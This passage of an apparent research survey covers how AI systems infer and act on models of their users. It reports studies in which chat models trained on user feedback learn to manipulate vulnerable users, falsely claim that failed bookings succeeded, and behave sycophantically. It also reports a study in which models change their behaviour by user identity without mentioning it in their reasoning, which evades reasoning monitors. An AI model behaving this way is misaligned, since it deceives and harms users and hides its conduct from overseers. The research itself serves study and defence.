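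Two defenders beat two attackers in 83% of games when they had all the concepts, but in only 23% when the list left out the attackers' positions and directions. Adding a channel of 23 unlabelled numbers, with those concepts still missing, raised the win rate to 51%, although the result varied widely between training runs. As in bird identification, when the list leaves out a useful fact, a model does better if it can get that fact through another channel.

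Leaving out the attackers' strategy barely hurt the defenders, who still won 80% of games. But the policy may have been able to infer the strategy anyway, because it still received positions as exact numbers and its network had a memory. The result is therefore weak evidence that a designer could remove a prediction of what others intend without hurting performance much. When the researchers set the strategy concept to "left" or "right" by hand in a larger game, the defenders moved to that side, so the policy did use the prediction to choose actions when the prediction was available.

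*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports a more direct test for leakage. Its agents predict facts about their teammates and choose actions from those predictions. After joint training in a game called Clean Up, replacing every prediction with the true value lowered the reward only slightly, so the policies relied very little on any extra information in the predictions. In a cooking game, using a stop-gradient to prevent the policy's loss from training the concept predictor also made little difference to the reward.

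This is reassuring, but the agents had little to gain from a leak. With a suitable weight on the concept loss, they earned as much reward as agents with no bottleneck, so the list probably contained nearly everything they needed. Mahinpei and colleagues saw large leaks when the list was incomplete. In the cooking game, the agents coordinated mainly by predicting which way their teammate was facing. Less reassuringly, when the researchers removed that concept from the list and trained new agents, those agents relied on whether the teammate had soup.

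### Limiting what actions reveal

Cundy and Ermon limit the policy's actions instead of its features. Their policy maximises reward subject to

I(a_t; u_t) < ε_t,

where a_t is the action at time t, u_t is the sensitive fact and ε_t is the allowance. A separate network learns to guess the sensitive fact from the action, and the policy pays a penalty when its actions make the right guess more likely. In tests that included allocating welfare using census data, the trained policies hid the sensitive facts.

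This scheme limits the use of H, but the features may still contain it. That may be enough for a designer who worries only about what the system does. However, a limit on single actions can miss a pattern across several. Suppose a policy picks its first action at random, then repeats it if H is yes and does the opposite if H is no. Anyone who sees both actions can work out H, even though either action alone reveals nothing about it. Cundy and Ermon discuss stricter limits that cover whole sequences.

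They also note that a policy can act to make the sensitive fact irrelevant. The shift-scheduling algorithm could buy equipment that lets employees work whatever their medical condition, and then assign shifts without regard to health. That is welcome for a medical condition, but with opinions or tastes the same freedom could encourage the policy to influence people. A recommender could reduce its penalty by steering all its users towards the same taste, because its actions could then reveal no difference in taste between them. SILI had a comparable incentive, since it earned reward for keeping its partner's strategy constant.

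Cundy and Ermon did not test for this effect. A designer could try to prevent it by calculating the penalty from the tastes people would have had without the recommender, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with reward. But predicting those tastes requires another model of people.

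## Chat models that infer who their user is

In a chat model, the human model and the policy are the same network. The developer first pretrains the network on a vast amount of text, most of which people wrote. At each position the network predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the loss is

−log p(next token | text so far).

Pretraining trains a network to give a higher probability to what a writer wrote next. Clues about the writer improve these predictions, because a teenager and a retired lawyer tend to finish the same sentence differently. Pretraining therefore produces a predictor of people. The developer then trains the same weights on sample answers and on reward. The function that predicted a person's next word now assigns probabilities to the assistant's next word, and the system acts by picking words according to those probabilities.

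AssistanceZero's policy head had about 6,000 weights of its own, but a chat model's policy shares all of its weights with the predictor, so there is nowhere to put a stop-gradient between them. The policy also starts out as the predictor itself, whereas subliminal learning requires one network to train on another's output.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) use this overlap to test whether a chat model's weights encode any expectation of how people react to answers. They have the model answer a question and then write the user's next message, where any such expectation should show up. The same network writes both turns, and only the label on the turn changes.

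Later training changes the weights, so researchers have to measure how much of the predictor remains usable. The input includes the user's own words, so clues about the user are always available. It is less clear whether the network turns those clues into something like a description of the user, and what effect that description has.

### Reading attributes from activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes on the activations (internal features) of Meta's Llama-2-Chat. The training conversations were synthetic, with a language model playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The probes identified these attributes with 94–98% accuracy. Accuracy was higher in deeper layers of the network, which the researchers took as evidence that the probes detected more than surface wording.

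*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) reanalysed these results using a simple classifier trained on counts of short sequences in the conversations' text, without access to the network. The classifier identified the attributes with 92–98% accuracy. Every published score for the probes that read attributes fell within the classifier's margin of error.

Garg proposes judging a probe by how much it adds to such a baseline:

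share recovered = (probe score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline),

where the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Suppose a probe scores 0.96 and the ceiling is 1. If the baseline is 0.95, the probe recovers a fifth of the available gap. If the baseline is 0.97, the share is negative. A difference of two points in the baseline, well within the error here, decides whether the probe has found anything. The same formula can also vindicate a probe. In a separate study of whether language models represent truth, probes scored 0.97 on a kind of statement they had not trained on, where the text baseline was at chance, so they recovered 94% of the gap.

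The users in the synthetic conversations were playing a role meant to reveal the attribute, so their words unsurprisingly gave it away. Garg concludes that the accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" an internal representation of the user. Without a better baseline, higher accuracy in deeper layers doesn't establish one either, because those layers gather information from many words into one place. A probe that reads one place could therefore improve with depth even if it detected only a count of revealing words.

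A harder test is to train on conversations from one source and test on another. When Garg did this with the text classifier, its accuracy fell to 76–90%, which leaves more room for a probe to outperform it.

Chen, Wu and colleagues also tested their probes on 19 real people, who chatted with the model about outfits, trips and exercise plans. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Nobody had told these participants to act out an attribute, so the result is more relevant than the synthetic one. But 17 of the 19 were under 35 and most were highly educated, so a probe could have done fairly well by always predicting the typical participant's attributes.

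### Editing the inferred user

Garg's objection that word counts can explain a probe's success doesn't apply when researchers change the activations and the answer changes, because the text stays the same. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a dashboard that showed people the attributes the probes had detected and let them override each one. When a participant who wanted a 10-day itinerary for the Maldives set socioeconomic status towards "low", the chatbot planned 8 days instead. While the dashboard listed the same participant, a man, as female, the chatbot suggested dresses to him, so the probe was wrong about him but matched what the model was doing.

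An edit can also change answers simply by disturbing the network, so it needs a comparison with random edits of the same size. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, made that comparison. Their method, published in September 2026, has four steps:

1. A chat model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The questions cover 13 attributes, such as gender, income and trust in AI, and the researchers record the probability of each answer.
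2. A copy of the model reads the conversation without the questions. A small trainable matrix, A, compresses its activations at one layer into a vector of 128 numbers.
3. Another copy receives a question without the conversation. A second matrix, B, adds the vector to its activations.
4. Training adjusts only A and B, until the copy that never saw the conversation gives the recorded answers.

The 128 numbers are an information bottleneck, since everything the last copy receives about the user passes through them. To edit the inferred user, the researchers take the average vector for one value of an attribute, subtract the average for another, and use B to add the difference to the model's activations. They count how many answers about the user change. Ordinary steering also adds a difference of averages, but computes it from the uncompressed activations.

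| Model | Edit through the compressed vector | Ordinary steering | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The gap is large for Llama and more modest for the other two. The edits also had side effects. In Llama, answers about the 12 untargeted attributes flipped 37% of the time on average, more often than ordinary steering flipped its intended target. Some of this may reflect real associations, since a model that takes a user to be richer may also take them to be better educated. Whatever the cause, a designer could not rely on this method to remove one fact about a person without changing others.

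These percentages concern answers to questions about the user, which is what A and B trained on. They don't measure how often an edit would change the model's ordinary replies. Holmov and colleagues do give examples in which an edit changed a film recommendation or the hero of a story, and they also found that a model's refusals depended partly on the intent it had inferred.

Their results also lend some support to Garg's criticism. Probes trained on prompts that explicitly stated something about the user scored 0.98–0.99 on similar prompts. On natural conversations, the same probes scored only 0.39–0.43 at recovering what the model had inferred, while guessing would score about 0.34.

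### From cues to recommendations

Recommendations are a better test of whether inferred attributes affect the policy. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in that one contained small cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as slang or mention of a festival. Neither conversation named the attribute, and both ended by asking for five film recommendations.

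Cues suggesting a Black user or a child significantly changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while cues suggesting a White user changed them in none. Yan and colleagues also measured how far the cues had moved the activations,

‖activations with cues − activations without cues‖ / ‖activations for the bare request‖.

The larger this number was, the further the recommendations tended to move, with a correlation of up to 0.87. When a conversation contained cues to two attributes, their effects on the activations roughly added up, but the recommendations moved 28–38% less than the sum of the shifts for each attribute alone.

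Yan and colleagues then removed the direction associated with a cue while the model wrote its answer, much as the erasure methods discussed earlier remove an attribute from features. This often reduced the cue's influence more than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. Performance on general benchmarks stayed about the same. So the policy was using the information about the cue. For some models and attributes, though, removing one attribute's influence also affected another's.

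Some designers instead want to strengthen the connection between what a model infers about its user and how it responds. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the parts of a network most responsible for adapting to a user's tastes and amplifies their effect.

### Changes that models rarely mention

A model may adapt to a user without showing it in its written reasoning. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this in *user awareness in frontier models* (2026) with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can put the user's email address in the model's context. They kept the tasks the same and varied the user's identity across 280 people, half of them famous.

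When the user was a famous person in AI, Claude said it was on average only 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, but a few names had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the result for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers stress that these effects are not evidence about the people named.

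Another model flagged an explicit mention of the user's identity in the reasoning in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), so monitoring the reasoning would have missed nearly all of the effect. The drop in confidence was about as large with reasoning turned off, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on reasoning in words. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Explicit mentions have become rarer in most families, although Gemini 3.5 Flash still made them in 63% of its reasoning.

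This is fairly direct evidence that information from training text about people reaches the policy. The prompt supplied a name and an affiliation, but information about what a particular researcher is famous for could only have come from the model's training. Zhong and colleagues think it unlikely that any company trained these reactions deliberately. But the experiments mostly measured models' statements about themselves and how they graded text, rather than how well they did important work, and none of the experiments rewarded a model for changing the user.

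### Training on users who reward the wrong answer

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) added that reward in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training made replies with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely, and the cycle then repeated with the updated model.

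In one of four settings, users sought support for a harmful habit and approved of encouragement. In another, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The other two involved advice about a risky decision and questions about politics. When all users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage the habits, claim that failed bookings had gone through, play down risks and agree with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also became more harmful.

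Most real users would not reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy-like setting with two kinds of user. Most had a background that implied independence, and they gave sensible feedback. A minority had a background that implied gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, and they rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage those habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

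To see why a small minority is enough, suppose vulnerable users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 30% of sound ones, while other users approve of 10% and 80%.

| Policy | Approval from vulnerable users (2%) | Approval from other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives sound advice | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Always gives harmful advice | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Harmful advice to vulnerable users only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

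Information about the user makes a harmful policy score higher than a sound one. A policy that can't distinguish between users does best by giving everyone sound advice, but one that can gains another 1.2 points by targeting the minority. Good feedback from the other users doesn't discourage this targeting.

Whether this counts as influence depends on the setting. In the therapy-like setting, the simulated user already wants encouragement and gives high ratings to replies that provide it, so the model can earn its reward without changing the person. The advice setting fits the stricter definition. The model made users more likely to take a harmful action, because users who took it had a good experience and then gave better ratings. The false booking confirmations also earned approval by making users believe something false. Williams and colleagues have evidence of both targeting and influence,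 but the 2% result comes from the setting where influence is least clear.

Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It also improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence. The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to screen conversations before training and discard harmful ones. Different versions gave it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale, and another used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Screening often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

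Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training on user feedback. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. One would expect this if the harmful behaviour appears only with users who resemble that minority, and the tests include few such users.

### Old knowledge or new learning

The targeting experiment does not establish that the model used what it had learned about gullible people in pretraining. The speed of learning suggests that it may have, since a language model presumably starts with some knowledge of how dependent and independent people differ, whereas LILI's robot had to learn from scratch how its partner reacted. But reward can also teach a policy to respond to any cue that predicts a thumbs up, even if the policy doesn't represent what the cue means. Williams and colleagues found that the exact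 difference between the two groups' descriptions didn't matter, and that targeting emerged even when the descriptions did not call vulnerable users gullible. These findings are consistent with both explanations.

To help separate them, researchers could mark vulnerable users with an arbitrary code and compare how quickly targeting develops with the code and with a description of the person's character. If it took just as long with either, the pretrained user model would be contributing little. Researchers could also remove the model's internal signal for gullibility before training, though the model might learn a new one from the reward.

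Williams and colleagues examined written reasoning from a model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable. When they gave the same person different character traits, the model produced different justifications, and it nearly always defended harmful replies as good for the user. They caution that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

### Where a user's opinion enters

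Information about a user can worsen a chat model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with users too readily. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding user profiles and retrieved memories worsened sycophantic bias by an average of 61.7% across 13 models.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a network responsible for sycophancy. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user stated a wrong opinion. They replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from the same question without the opinion, to see which replacements restored the right answer.

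At around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion started to affect the position where the model writes its answer, while the answer emerged from layer 17. A few attention heads carried the opinion. (Attention heads move information between word positions and are unrelated to the output heads discussed so far.) Replacing the activity of the four most important attention heads cut sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%.

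Switching heads off is a cruder test, because it also removes anything else they do. Switching off one head raised accuracy by as much as 44 percentage points when the user stated a wrong opinion, and lowered it by at most 6 points when the user stated none. Switching off a small set of heads removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy. In the Mistral and Gemma models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

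When the user described the answer without naming it, mostly the same heads carried the user's opinion. But when the user only asked whether the model was sure, a largely different set of heads made the model give in, and several of them appeared to suppress its original answer. Removing the opinion heads would therefore not stop every kind of giving in.

Chen, Ying and colleagues also examined the pretrained model. Seven of the ten most important opinion heads in the instruction-trained model were already among the pretrained model's top ten. Instruction training raised the average effect of the ten strongest from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 means that replacing a head's activity fully restores the original answer. The heads that retrieve answers barely changed. Instruction training therefore strengthened a mechanism that had already formed during pretraining.

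However, that mechanism may not be a model of the user. The pretrained network did not distinguish a user's turn from other text, so the researchers inserted the wrong answer as a plain statement of fact. The heads still responded to it, which suggests that they carry claims from the text regardless of who makes them.

### The cost of removing deference

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad reached a similar view. They gave four frontier models factual questions together with a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed claims from experts, reference works and tool results far more often than claims from the user. They followed the user's claim about equally often when told that the user would see the answer and when told that only a private grader would. This counts against the idea that the models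 were mainly trying to please the reader, at least on factual questions.

Models that deferred less to users also tended to adopt fewer suggestions from credible sources. When Shapira and colleagues included questions that the models had initially got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 was less sycophantic, but it also missed many corrections.

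To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers turned to smaller open models and scored each weight w by

−w · (slope of the loss with respect to w),

which estimates how much less likely a sycophantic reply would become if w were zero. If w is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, removing the weight should raise the loss on that reply by about 0.1. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, out of billions.

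Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and wordings, and general abilities stayed close to normal. But the models also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source pointed to the right one. The weights were chosen without any examples of such corrections, so this is good evidence that sycophancy and correcting mistakes partly depend on the same weights.

Chen, Ying and colleagues' result is compatible with this. They measured accuracy on questions with no opinion in the prompt, and a model that no longer used anyone's input would do well on those. Testing their intervention on prompts with correct opinions and reliable sources would show whether it has the same drawback.

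Some deference based on who the user is may also be desirable. A LessWrong post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, links the user's apparent education to how readily the model backs down. One commenter replied that a coding assistant ought to yield more readily to a good programmer than to someone who doesn't know what they are doing. That is reasonable for relevant expertise, but general education is a poor substitute for it.

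Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that sycophancy and useful updating may be partly separable. When they chose 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third matched the set they had chosen for sycophancy. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, 70–85% matched, so chance variation in the examples doesn't fully explain the difference between the two sets. They expect that separating the behaviours will probably require further training aimed at both, because removing weights from a finished model reduces useful updating as well as sycophancy.
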